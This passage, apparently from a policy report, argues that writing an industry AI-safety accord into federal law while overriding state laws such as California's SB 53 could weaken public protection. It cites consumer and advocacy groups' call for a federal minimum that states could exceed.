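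Codification could also leave the public with less protection than it has now. The Senate negotiators' September draft would have overridden state AI laws, and Cruz wants any federal standard to address them. In a letter to the Senate that month, Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026), Consumer Reports, Public Citizen and other groups asked Congress to set a minimum that states could exceed. They also wanted the government, rather than the companies, to set binding standards. If Congress wrote only the accord's four layers into law and overrode California's SB 53, a company would have to hire an auditor but would no longer risk a fine for breaking its own safety framework.
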